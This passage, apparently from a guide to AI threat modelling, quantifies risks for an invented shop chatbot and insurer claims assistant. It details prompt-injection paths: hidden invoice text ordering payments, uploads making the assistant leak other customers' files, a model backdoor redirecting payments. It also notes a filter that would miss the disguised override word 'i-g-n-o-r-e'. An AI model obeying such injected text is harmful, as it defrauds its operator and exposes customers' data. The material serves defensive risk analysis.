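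These sources are most useful together because they support different parts of credibility. An experiment can show capability and a vulnerability record can show access, but only incidents and threat reports are likely to show that anyone wants to carry out the attack. The shop's own test, in which 6 of 40 attempts returned a stranger's record, is better evidence about its chatbot than anything in a public database. But staff made those attempts as part of their job, so the test can't show whether fraudsters would try the same attack.

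### What HiddenLayer's survey can support

HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security products for AI, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. It announced that agents were involved in one in eight of the AI breaches the leaders reported, and that 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past 12 months.

One in eight is a share of breaches, so it doesn't mean one organisation in eight has had a breach involving an agent. The announcement doesn't give the number of breaches. If there were 80, ten would have involved an agent, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 22%.

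Even an exact share of breaches wouldn't show that agents are unusually dangerous, because that also depends on how many are in use. If agents made up 5% of these organisations' AI systems, their share of breaches would be two and a half times their share of systems, but if they made up 25%, it would be only half. HiddenLayer says agents are in the early stages of deployment, which makes the lower figure more plausible, but it doesn't give a count.

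The 31% represents about 78 people. In a random sample of 250, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. But the announcement doesn't explain how HiddenLayer found its respondents, and people who agree to answer questions about AI security may be more worried about it than their colleagues. The announcement also wrongly describes 31% as "over a third".

Another result is hard to interpret. According to HiddenLayer, 53% admitted withholding reports of a breach for fear of backlash. Only an organisation that has had a breach can withhold a report of one, so either more than half of these organisations have had an AI breach, or the question covered other kinds of breach or only some of the respondents.

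HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the results. Respondents most often cited malware in public collections of models and code as the source of breaches (35%), and HiddenLayer sells a product that checks models before deployment. It also sells products that find and monitor an organisation's AI systems, which might appeal to the 31%. This doesn't make the numbers false, and a company that works on a problem every day may ask better questions than an outsider would. But HiddenLayer chose the questions and which answers to announce, and both choices could exaggerate the problem.

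The survey is reasonable evidence that some organisations think agents have already played a part in breaches, and that many can't tell whether anyone has breached their AI. This gives the shop good reason to check whether its logs would reveal an attack. But the survey isn't evidence of how likely someone is to breach the shop's chatbot, so "one in eight" doesn't belong in an entry as a probability.

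### Academic attackers and real ones

Researchers have long studied attackers more sophisticated than those most companies meet. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against AI systems, and that security staff had therefore not made academic defences a priority. It calls on researchers to describe attackers precisely and to consider what an attack costs. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer et al., 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners and notes that little was known about attacks outside the laboratory.

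In a later, larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could reach in their AI systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack. Every kind was possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they usually do. Only 4.1% of practitioners let outsiders both see the model and send it inputs, as the most powerful evasion attacks require, while 34.6% let outsiders at least send inputs.

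Research and practice also differed on how many queries an attacker could make. Most of the 40 papers on model stealing described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of practitioners set a limit in that range. More than a third allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% had no limit.

Most papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. They may have overestimated how much data attackers could reach, since Grosse and colleagues estimated that fewer than 11% of practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. But attackers may not need to alter that much, because Souly and colleagues later planted a simple backdoor with only 250 documents.

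The survey relies on practitioners' accounts of their own systems, and its sample leans towards Europe and North America. It describes what outsiders could reach in mid-2023, but not how often they attacked. Grosse and colleagues didn't send the questionnaire to people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the shop's developer would not have qualified. Anyone can ask the shop's chatbot an unlimited number of questions, and in that respect it fits the academic assumptions better than most of the surveyed systems did.

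Newer evidence is thin. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it should not count as separate evidence.

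The lack of gradients in real attacks is also of limited reassurance, because attackers can find the same weaknesses by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever ones fool the detector best, and repeat.

### Ranking the credible threats

Suppose 12 of the 60 paths pass the test. Many organisations would now score each path from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the scores. These scales are ordinal, which means the numbers show rank but not how far apart the ranks are. The shop might use them to compare forbidden refunds with decoy problems that someone hides in reviews to increase the supplier's bill.

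| | Forbidden refunds | Decoys in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frequency | 50 a year | Once in five years |
| Loss each time | €50 | €2,000 |
| Likelihood score | 4 (10 to 100 times a year) | 2 (once in one to ten years) |
| Impact score | 1 (under €100) | 3 (€1,000 to €10,000) |
| Scores multiplied | 4 | 6 |
| Average loss per year | €2,500 | €400 |

The decoys rank above the refunds, although the refunds cost over six times as much. Multiplying the scores gives a likelihood of 4 twice the weight of a 2, but on this scale a 4 means roughly a hundred times as many attacks. Adding the scores would suit a scale with tenfold steps better, but here it produces a tie.

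Ordinal scales also exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. A loss of €9,900 scores one point less than a loss of €10,100, which scores the same as a loss of €99,000. If the scale uses only words, the owner may think "likely" means once a year while the developer thinks it means once a week. Scores are still useful for a quick first sort, as long as the document defines each one.

A better method is to estimate how often the attack will succeed and what it will cost:

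expected loss per year = successful attacks per year × average loss per attack

Raff and colleagues use a similar formula, in which risk exposure is the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Nobody at the shop knows either number exactly, so the staff should estimate ranges. For the theft of customers' addresses, they might be 90% confident that it will happen between 0.02 and 0.5 times a year (once in 50 years to once in two years) and cost between €20,000 and €60,000.

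Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of €400 to €30,000 a year. That is wider than necessary, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If they are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the 90% range is about €630 to €19,000. The midpoint on the same logarithmic scale is about €3,500, but the expected loss is the average, which is about €5,900 because a few very bad outcomes pull it up.

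The theft would therefore rank above the refunds, but this ranking is uncertain because the refunds' €2,500 lies well inside the theft's range. Most of the uncertainty is in the frequency, whose high estimate is 25 times the low one, compared with three times for the cost. The staff would learn more about the ranking by finding out whether a script can use the chat window than by refining their estimate of the compensation. They should list possible injuries in a separate column, so that a threat that could injure a child doesn't end up at the bottom because its financial loss is small.

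Frequency estimates also affect which safeguards are worth buying. Suppose the shop's image model is right about 95% of honest photos, and 1% of the photos it receives are fakes designed to fool it. Raff and colleagues calculate when a hardened model would be worth having, assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened one is no worse on fakes than on honest photos. The ordinary model is wrong about 5% of the honest photos and all of the fakes, so it is wrong about 5.95% of all photos. A hardened model therefore has to be right at least 94.05% of the time, before counting the extra cost of training it. If a successful fake costs the shop ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 86%.

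The shop can check the 1% figure by having someone examine a random sample of photos. If that person finds no fakes among 300 photos, the statistical rule of thumb used for the chatbot test puts the upper limit on the share of fakes at 1%, provided that the person can recognise a fake.

### Severe threats with no recorded case

Suppose someone plants a backdoor in the supplier's model, so that a trigger makes the chatbot send customers to a fraudulent payment page. The staff think this could cost the shop €500,000 and force it to close. They find no report of such an attack on any retailer.

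How much the lack of reports means depends on how likely they were to hear about an attack. Suppose they start with a 20% suspicion that someone has already done this to a retailer. If such an attack had a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should reduce their suspicion to about 2%, but if it had a 10% chance, only to about 18%. The lower chance is probably more realistic, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and victims may blame an ordinary mistake by the model or keep quiet.

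It would be just as wrong to rank the backdoor first only because nobody can rule it out. If the staff guess that it will happen once in 100 years, the expected loss is €5,000 a year, twice that of the refunds. If they guess once in 10,000 years, it is €50 a year. They have no data to choose between these guesses, so the threat's rank would depend entirely on whose guess they used. They could also invent a dozen other ways for the shop to lose €500,000, and these would all rank above the refunds, which happen almost every week.

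It is more useful to calculate how often the backdoor would have to occur to outrank the refunds. Dividing €2,500 by €500,000 gives 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. The staff can then ask whether they have any reason to think it occurs more often than that.

Suppose 1,000 retailers have used chatbots like this for three years without a reported case. If every case would have become public, the upper limit is three divided by 3,000 retailer-years, or 0.1% a year, and the backdoor ranks below the refunds. If only one case in ten would have become public, the limit is 1%, and the staff can't tell from the record which threat ranks higher. The record is even weaker evidence if all the retailers use the same supplier, because one backdoor could affect them all at once. The staff would then have only three years of experience with one model, which is almost no evidence about something that might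 happen once in 200.

They can judge the threat better by looking at each step the attack requires. The poisoning experiments show that planting a backdoor is possible, but an attacker would still have to get poisoned documents into this supplier's training data and the trigger into customers' chats. Evidence that someone had done either against a commercial model would be a reason to rank the entry higher.

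Until then, the backdoor belongs on the list of unproven threats, with its largest plausible loss beside it. Fifty refunds a year and a closure once in 200 years have the same expected loss, but the shop can survive only the refunds. The risk of closure therefore justifies a cheap precaution even if the backdoor ranks low. The developer could have the website remove any payment link that doesn't lead to the shop's own checkout, which would also stop a hostile review from sending customers to a fraudulent page.

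## A worked example: an insurer's claims assistant

This example uses an invented insurer and invented figures, which are unsuitable for a real threat landscape. The insurer sells home and travel insurance to 60,000 customers, who make about 22,000 claims a year, 20,000 of them for €5,000 or less. Its AI assistant reads the documents customers upload, searches policy and claims files, and can pay up to €500 on a claim without human approval.

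Real insurers are more cautious. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), only 84 of the 957 uses in the survey involved agents. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a fairly similar system in Australia, in which seven agents process claims under A$500 for food that spoiled in a power cut, but a person always decides whether to pay.

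### Scope, assets and trust boundaries

The head of claims wants to raise the payment limit to €5,000 so that her staff no longer have to approve mid-sized claims. The landscape should help her decide whether to raise the limit and which controls to buy. It uses evidence from the past two years, and she will rely on it for the next 12 months. The security manager will read it too, mainly for the attack paths.

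The insurer uses a supplier's language model through an API and has never trained it on the insurer's own data. The threat landscape covers the assistant, the files it can search, its payment tool and the staff who approve larger claims. It excludes the supplier's data centre, which the purchasing department covers in the contract, and break-ins to the office network, which the security manager assesses separately. Overpayments to people who haven't tried to deceive the assistant go in the general list of risks instead.

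The assets are the insurer's money, the claims files, the payment rules, the passwords of the assistant's accounts, and the service itself. The people named in the files are assets too, and some files contain medical reports from travel claims. Stored conversations are also assets, but they are easy to overlook. *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent*, a guide from the insurance software company Guidewire, warns that masking personal data on the screen may leave it intact in the stored history.

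Uploaded documents cross a trust boundary when they reach the assistant. Other boundaries lie between the assistant and the payment tool, between the assistant and the messages it sends to customers, and between the insurer and the model's supplier.

The insurer can't treat its claims files as high trust, because customers, doctors and repair firms wrote much of what is in them. A hidden instruction in an old file could take effect when the assistant opens the file to compare it with a new claim. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter that works through a similar drawing, does treat the databases and model as high trust, with the interface as medium trust and the user as low trust.

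### Seven threats

Most of the people who might attack the assistant are customers. They already have access to it, but the insurer knows their names and bank accounts, so they have good reason to fear being caught. Criminals who use stolen identities have less to fear. An employee who can change the payment rules doesn't need to trick the assistant.

The staff end up with seven entries, which the table shows in shortened form. Where an attack affects two dimensions, the table lists the primary one first.

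| Threat | Actor | Attack path | Dimension | Evidence | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of claims files | Criminals who want a ransom | Upload a document that makes the assistant search other people's files and send them out | Confidentiality; compliance | Worked once in a staff test | €20,000 to €100,000 |
| False summary of a large claim | Claimants who want more than €5,000 | Bury a false finding in a 60-page report; a person approves the claim after reading only the summary | Integrity | Worked in a staff test | €800 to €16,000 |
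| Payment fraud | Claimants who want up to €500 | Upload an invoice with hidden instructions to pay | Integrity | 3 of 1,000 test documents led to a payment | €100 to €10,000 |
| Slow service after a storm | Extortionists | Submit hundreds of documents that take the assistant a long time to process; demand money to stop | Availability | No known attempt; claims surge after storms | €2,000 to €8,000 |
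| Engineered complaint | A firm that pursues claims for a fee | Coax the assistant into stating a wrong legal deadline; threaten to tell the regulator unless the insurer settles | Compliance; integrity | 2 of 50 test chats gave a wrong deadline | €600 to €3,000 |
| Changed payment rules | An employee in debt | Raise the limit in the settings; pay an accomplice | Integrity | One person can change the setting alone | €250 to €1,000 |
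| Former partner finds an address | A violent man who shares a policy with his victim | Ask the assistant where it sent her last letter | Safety; confidentiality | 9 of 20 test chats revealed the address | Not in money |

The staff estimated each loss by multiplying a frequency by a cost. For example, they gave the slowdown a 5% to 20% chance of happening in a year and expected it to cost €40,000 in overtime. Allianz's account supports the idea that such an attack would do the most harm after a storm. Before Allianz introduced its agents, a simple food claim could take four days or more because staff were busy with more complex claims from the same disaster.

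The false summary is a separate entry from payment fraud because human approval doesn't reliably prevent it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injected text on five models that write compliance documents. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attempts to override the instructions succeeded 30% of the time, but attempts to falsify the content succeeded every time. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded much less often, 10.7% of the time on average, but the rates for four kinds of attack were between 0% and 5%, so some other kind must have worked far more often. The tests used synthetic documents, and real claims may be messier. A model can ignore every instruction in a document and still repeat a false statement from it, so whoever approves a large claim needs to open the report.

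### Two entries in full

The table below gives all seven fields for payment fraud and for the leak.

| Field | Payment fraud | Leak of claims files |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Customers with a few hours to spend, who know what others post online and would mind being caught | One or two skilled criminals with several weeks to spend and a supply of stolen identities |
| Objective | A payment for a loss that never happened | Copies of thousands of files, to demand a ransom for not publishing them |
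| Attack path | Claim for less than €500; upload an invoice with white text on a white background; the assistant follows the text (prompt injection) and orders the payment | Buy a cheap travel policy; make a claim; upload a document that tells the assistant to find other files and attach them to its reply; repeat with a script |
| Asset | The insurer's money | The claims files of 25,000 people |
| Dimension | Integrity | Confidentiality, with compliance affected as a result |
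| Conditions | The assistant reads text that people can't see, and the payment tool accepts its decision | The assistant's account can open every file, and nobody checks outgoing messages |
| Evidence | 3 of 1,000 test documents led to a payment; nobody has searched past claims for hidden text | One test returned a stranger's file; the logs show no attack |

**Payment fraud.** The staff have no count of past attempts, so they estimate one from job applications, where people have a similar reason to mislead an AI system. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that at least 1% of 200,000 résumés contained hidden instructions. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. These rates would mean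 200 to 2,000 attempts a year among the 20,000 claims of up to €5,000.

The upper end is probably too high. ManpowerGroup's figure counts hidden text in general, which may include the older trick of adding invisible keywords. Claimants may also be less willing to try hidden text, since they could face prosecution if caught, while a job applicant would lose an offer.

The staff base the success rate on their own test, in which three of 1,000 attempts led to a payment. That is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%. They round the interval to between 0.1% and 1%.

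Success rates in published tests are similar to or higher than the staff's estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes a test of 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked well across different models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. If the attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol had been independent, at least one in 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, so some tasks seem to resist an attacker however often he tries. The average rate in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues was also higher than the staff's estimate, but its participants knew more about their target than the insurer's fraudsters would.

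The calculation is then simple:

200 attempts × 0.1% × €500 = €100 a year

2,000 attempts × 1% × €500 = €10,000 a year

Multiplying attempts by a fixed success rate is reasonable, because Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout their competition. They also found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If one such person posted a working invoice online, hundreds of customers could copy it, and the 1% success rate would be far too low. The rate also depends on the model, and at 3.1% the upper end would be €31,000.

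The staff guess that the chance of a leak in any given year is 1% to 5%. They estimate that a leak would cost €2 million, made up of €1 million to notify and compensate 25,000 people, €400,000 for investigators and lawyers, and a €600,000 fine.

1% × €2,000,000 = €20,000 a year

5% × €2,000,000 = €100,000 a year

The fine is a compliance consequence, but the staff count it only in the entry for the leak. A separate compliance entry would count the same €6,000 to €30,000 a year twice.

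The evidence for the leak is much weaker than the evidence for the fraud. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) simulates an attack in which hostile text makes a banking agent email personal data to an attacker. This supports the attack path but not the 1% or the 5%, and the simulated attacker knows more about the system than he would about a commercial product. The staff therefore calculate how far off their estimates would have to be to change the ranking. The leak's expected cost would be lower than the highest estimate for payment fraud only if its chance were below 0.5% a year (€10,000 ÷ €2,000,000), or once in 200 years. Few of them would put the chance that low, because a test has already returned a stranger's file.

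### Harm that the money column can't rank

A man and a woman share a travel policy. After they separate, she moves away to escape his violence, and later files a claim for lost luggage using her new address. He then asks the assistant where it sent the letter about the claim. A login doesn't stop him because he has a right to use the policy, and a single answer would reveal her address.

The staff could put a price on this. If they guessed that he would find and injure her once in 100 years, and that the insurer would pay €50,000 in compensation, the entry would be €500 a year. It would then rank below the engineered complaint, which at worst would lose the insurer some money and embarrass it.

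Microsoft recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. It argues that in a system used worldwide, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. That argument doesn't apply to this insurer, where, at one interaction per claim, such an event would happen about once every 45 years. But the recommendation is still right here, because the compensation measures what the insurer would pay, not the harm to the woman. The entry therefore states the harm as "one person seriously injured or killed" and is kept separate from the ranking by money.

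The countermeasure also takes little effort. The assistant never needs to state an address, so the developers can have the software remove addresses from its replies. Automatic masking would not do this without extra work. Guidewire says its built-in masking recognises structured data such as card and phone numbers, but not names, addresses or medical histories.

### A threat the staff excluded

A staff member proposed an eighth entry, in which a group of customers submits hundreds of false claims over several years until the model learns to approve similar ones. This kind of poisoning is a real attack on systems that learn from the public, and the group would have a motive.

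The staff excluded data poisoning through customers' documents because the insurer doesn't train the model and its contract forbids the supplier to train on those documents. A false claim can stay in the files and mislead the assistant when it reads them later, but the landscape already covers that as prompt injection or a false summary.

The exclusion might not hold for another insurer. DLA Piper reports that 21% of the companies in the EIOPA survey fine-tune models on their own data. The staff therefore record the reason beside the excluded threat, with a note to reconsider the exclusion if the insurer starts to fine-tune or the supplier changes the contract.

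### Raising the limit to €5,000

If nothing changes except the limit, each successful payment fraud costs ten times as much:

200 attempts × 0.1% × €5,000 = €1,000 a year

2,000 attempts × 1% × €5,000 = €100,000 a year

The leak still costs €20,000 to €100,000 a year, so the two ranges now overlap and the staff can no longer be sure which loss is larger. Under the old limit, the highest estimate for the fraud was half the lowest estimate for the leak.

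Although the two ranges overlap, the chance that the fraud costs more than the leak is only about 9%, if the estimates are independent 90% ranges that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But this assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, and it probably won't. A fraudster can now expect €0.50 to €5 per attempt, which is hardly worth forging an invoice for. With the higher limit, he could expect €5 to €50, and a gang could make a living from that. If the number of attempts tripled, the range for the fraud would be €3,000 to €300,000.

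The staff then compare three controls at both limits. The first restricts the assistant's searches to the claim it is working on, which they assume would remove four-fifths of the expected loss from the leak. The remaining fifth comes from other routes, such as stolen passwords. The second is a program that compares a document's digital text with what a person can see on the page, which they assume would stop half of the payment fraud. The third is a human review, which costs €6. Each year, 14,000 claims are for €500 or less.

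| Control | Cost per year | Loss prevented with a €500 limit | Loss prevented with a €5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit searches to the open claim | €12,000 | €16,000 to €80,000 | €16,000 to €80,000 |
| Check documents for hidden text | €6,000 | €50 to €5,000 | €500 to €50,000 |
| Have a person approve every payment up to the limit | €84,000, or €120,000 with the higher limit | €100 to €10,000 | €1,000 to €100,000 |

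Restricting the searches is worth the money at either limit, even if the lowest estimate is right. Having a person approve every payment costs more than it could save at either limit, even under the last row's assumption that reviewers catch every fraud.

The check for hidden text is the only control the limit affects. With a €500 limit, the check costs more than it could save. With a €5,000 limit, the average expected fraud is about €16,000 a year, so the check would save about €8,000 and cost €6,000. It would save more if the higher limit attracted more fraudsters.

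Some controls cost so little that the insurer should have them at any limit. For example, it could pay only into bank accounts it has already verified. Guidewire recommends telling the model to treat uploaded documents as data, never as instructions, and filtering the text before the model sees it. The filter needs testing. According to a comment in Guidewire's sample code, the filter catches the disguised word "i-g-n-o-r-e", but the code replaces the hyphens with spaces and then searches for the unbroken word, so it would miss it.

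The approval rule in the same guide sends a claim to a person if the agent recommends a settlement or estimates the exposure above a threshold. The agent makes that estimate after reading documents that a fraudster may have written, so a document that can get a false claim approved might also lower the estimate. Guidewire's design sends every settlement to a person whatever the estimate, but this insurer lets the assistant pay small claims alone. Its payment software should therefore check the amount it is about to send against the limit. It should also add up payments to the same account, because a fraudster could otherwise collect €5,000 in ten smaller payments.

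The supplier's own safeguards are harder to evaluate. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a browser, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards, and none did with the strongest ones. Karagjaur tested Mistral Small 3.1 with a set of jailbreak prompts and found that the official safety measure reduced harmful answers only from 78% to 70%. These tests used different attacks on different models, so the insurer would have to repeat its own test with the safeguards on and off.

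The case for raising the limit at all is less clear. Raising it would save 6,000 reviews a year, worth €36,000, but each successful fraud could cost €4,500 more than it does now. The change therefore pays for itself if there are fewer than eight successful frauds a year, or fewer than about seven once the insurer has paid for the hidden-text check. The current estimate ranges from 0.2 to 20 a year.

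The head of claims can't settle this by auditing a sample of payments. With seven frauds among 20,000 payments, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 70% of the time. But the hidden-text check runs on every document, so it would count most of the attempts that use hidden text, and staff could then look at each flagged claim. She could buy the check now, run it for three months with the limit at €500, and then decide with a much better idea of how many people are trying. The three months would cost €1,500, a reasonable price for information about a €36,000 decision, even though the fraud prevented at that limit would not justify buying the check.

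### What the head of claims can decide

Suppose that instead of this landscape, the head of claims had received a memo saying that the assistant is risky. She would probably have stopped it from making payments, since that looks like the most dangerous thing it does. This would cost €84,000 a year in extra reviews and prevent at most €10,000 of payment fraud. The assistant could still search every claims file, so the leak would be just as likely, and the former partner could still get his address.

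The memo would have equally supported switching the assistant off, buying a product that detects poisoned training data, or raising the limit to €5,000.

With the landscape, she can limit the file searches and remove addresses from replies this month, without waiting for better estimates. She can require a second person to approve changes to the payment rules. She can turn down the product that protects against poisoned training data, because the insurer has no training data, and postpone the higher limit until the attempts have been counted. Her colleagues can also challenge specific estimates. Someone who wants the higher limit now would have to argue that there will be fewer than seven successful frauds a year, and someone who thinks the search restriction is a waste of €12,000 would have to argue that the chance of a leak is below 0.75% a year.

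## Checking a threat landscape and keeping it current

The insurer's head of claims is about to spend money based on seven entries, so someone who didn't write them should check them first. With only seven, the reviewer can read them all. If a bank has 40 entries, its reviewer might have time for only ten, and should pick them at random so that the authors can't offer their best ones. If eight of the 40 have no real evidence behind them, a random ten will include at least one of them about 92% of the time.

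For each entry, the reviewer asks for the evidence itself, such as the test log or the incident report. The insurer's entry for the leak would do badly because it records that one test returned a stranger's file but omits the number of tests. One success in five attempts would be alarming and one in 5,000 much less so, and the staff's guess of 1% to 5% a year should depend on that rate. The mistake happened during collection, when nobody wrote down the failed attempts. If the evidence turns out to be a percentage from a vendor's survey, the staff made their mistake when they judged credibility. If it is a test of a model that the supplier has since replaced, they probably didn't record the model's version when they set the scope.

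### Leftover assets and actors

The reviewer can then draw a grid with a row for each asset and a column for each entry, and mark which assets each attack would harm. Two of the insurer's seven assets have empty rows: the passwords of the assistant's accounts and the stored conversations. An empty row isn't necessarily a mistake. The security manager's separate assessment may already cover the passwords, in which case the landscape only has to mention that assessment. The stored conversations look like an omission, because they may contain the same medical details as the claims files, and restricting the assistant's searches doesn't protect them. The staff listed the assets while setting the scope, but they wrote the entries by thinking about attackers and never went back to the list.

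Actors need a similar check. If the landscape lists "nation states" without an entry on what a state would want from a claims assistant, somebody has probably copied the actors from a general list. Its writers should add an objective or delete the actor.

### Two people, one set of incidents

Labels are only useful if different people apply them in the same way. To check this, two people can take the same 50 incidents and each assign a primary dimension to every one, without seeing the other's answers. Suppose they agree on 40. Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

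κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both people label 60% of the incidents integrity, 30% confidentiality and 10% availability, they would agree on 46% by chance (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), and kappa is 0.63. If both label 90% integrity and 10% confidentiality, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 40 matches, none of them on confidentiality, give a kappa of −0.11.

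For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), two researchers separately coded 303 paid tasks from an online marketplace. They first decided whether each task was relevant to security (κ = 0.86), then sorted the relevant ones into six kinds of abuse (κ = 0.81). If they still disagreed about a task's relevance after discussion, they left it out. A threat landscape might do better to keep a disputed incident and mark it as disputed, since leaving it out could hide a threat.

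Annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026) labelled the attack techniques in sentences from threat reports, with inter-annotator kappas of 0.74 and 0.76 on two datasets. When a sentence described two actions, such as stealing a password and then moving to another system, they often disagreed about which was primary.

These results make 0.7 a reasonable target. If a team falls short and most of the disagreements involve the same two labels, either their definitions overlap or the team has no rule for choosing the primary one. If the disagreements are spread across many labels, the incident descriptions probably lack detail, which is a problem with data collection.

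### Incidents that happened later

Incidents used to write a threat landscape can't show whether it predicts anything, because they were already known when it was written. A better test is to keep a dated copy, wait six months, and try to match each new incident at a comparable system to an entry.

| What the reviewer finds | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The attack went through a component that isn't on the drawing | Scope |
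| No entry has an actor with this objective | Threat actors |
| The actor and asset match, but the attacker took another route | Attack path |
| The staff had considered the threat and rejected it | Credibility |
| The entry is so general that almost any incident would match it | Conditions and evidence |

An incident that the landscape missed doesn't prove that the staff reasoned badly, since unlikely things sometimes happen. There will also be few incidents, so the coverage estimate will be imprecise. If the landscape covers 17 of 20 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its true coverage runs from 62% to 97%.

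Before starting, the reviewer has to decide what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions include harm that could have happened but didn't, and others exclude it. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database counts a near-harm as an incident but files a potential harm separately, as an issue. Without a rule, a reviewer who likes the landscape may count the near misses it predicted and ignore the others.

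Landscapes based mainly on research papers will probably miss ordinary attacks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) looks for threats missing from ATLAS, partly by searching the AI Incident Database. It labels six of eight cases from the database as traditional attacks and two as adversarial. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) similarly concludes that researchers favour novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice. Before scoring the landscape, the reviewer should remove unreliable outputs that no attacker caused.

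### One attack under several names

Many organisations combine several frameworks, so the same attack can appear in a landscape more than once. OWASP, known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on language models. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives names from OWASP's 2025 list and from ATLAS, and these names match roughly as follows.

| Attack | OWASP | ATLAS |
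|---|---|---|
| Get a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions | System Prompt Leakage | LLM Meta Prompt Extraction |
| Run up the owner's bill | Unbounded Consumption | Cost Harvesting |
| Slow the service for other users | Unbounded Consumption | Denial of ML Service |
| Copy the model through its API | Unbounded Consumption | Exfiltration via ML Inference API |

Someone who imported both lists would have six names for four attacks. The reviewer should compare entries by actor, objective, path and asset rather than by name, because Unbounded Consumption covers two attacks on availability and one on confidentiality. If entries match on all four, the authors should merge them and keep the other names as search labels.

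An attack in one threat list can fit several categories in another. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. One is the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after people have come to trust it. This attack falls under several categories in OWASP's list for agents.

### Categories that mix causes with effects

OWASP's Top 10 lists both Prompt Injection, a technique, and Sensitive Information Disclosure, a result. An incident in which a fraudster uses prompt injection to obtain sensitive information fits both categories, so two careful people could label it differently.

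Incidents are hard to sort when categories overlap. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort thousands of incidents. Only 31% of the incidents filed under Hidden Context Exposure, the newer name for System Prompt Leakage, belonged there. The models struggled to separate it from prompt injection, because attackers often expose hidden instructions to help them write a better injection. Similarly, a deepfake video with false political claims fits three of the candidate categories, one for its content, one for its purpose and one for its medium.

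The seven fields of a threat entry avoid most of this confusion because the technique goes in the attack path field and the result in the dimension field. The AI Incident Database similarly hosts separate taxonomies for the causes of failures and the harm they do. An organisation can use any number of taxonomies if each has its own column.

### A top-ten list in place of analysis

If a reviewer finds that a landscape has ten entries with OWASP's names in OWASP's order, its writers probably skipped the scoping step. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that OWASP's list is clear and practical but doesn't aim to categorise attackers' tactics and techniques in detail, so it can't supply the attack paths.

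Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, compared its expert ranking with public records of incidents. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson ranked the same risks by how often they appeared in 6,639 incidents, most of them from software vulnerability databases, after correcting for errors by the models that sorted the incidents. The two rankings agreed only weakly on the 17 risks that could be compared. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises near misses less than large differences, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance.

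| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning of an agent's memory | 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

Neither ranking is obviously right. Lambros and Wilson suggest that fewer successful prompt injection attacks become public because companies actively defend against them. They also suggest that memory poisoning is too new to have left many records. Misinformation ranks high partly because one source contains many deepfakes. OWASP's 2026 list gives the experts three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

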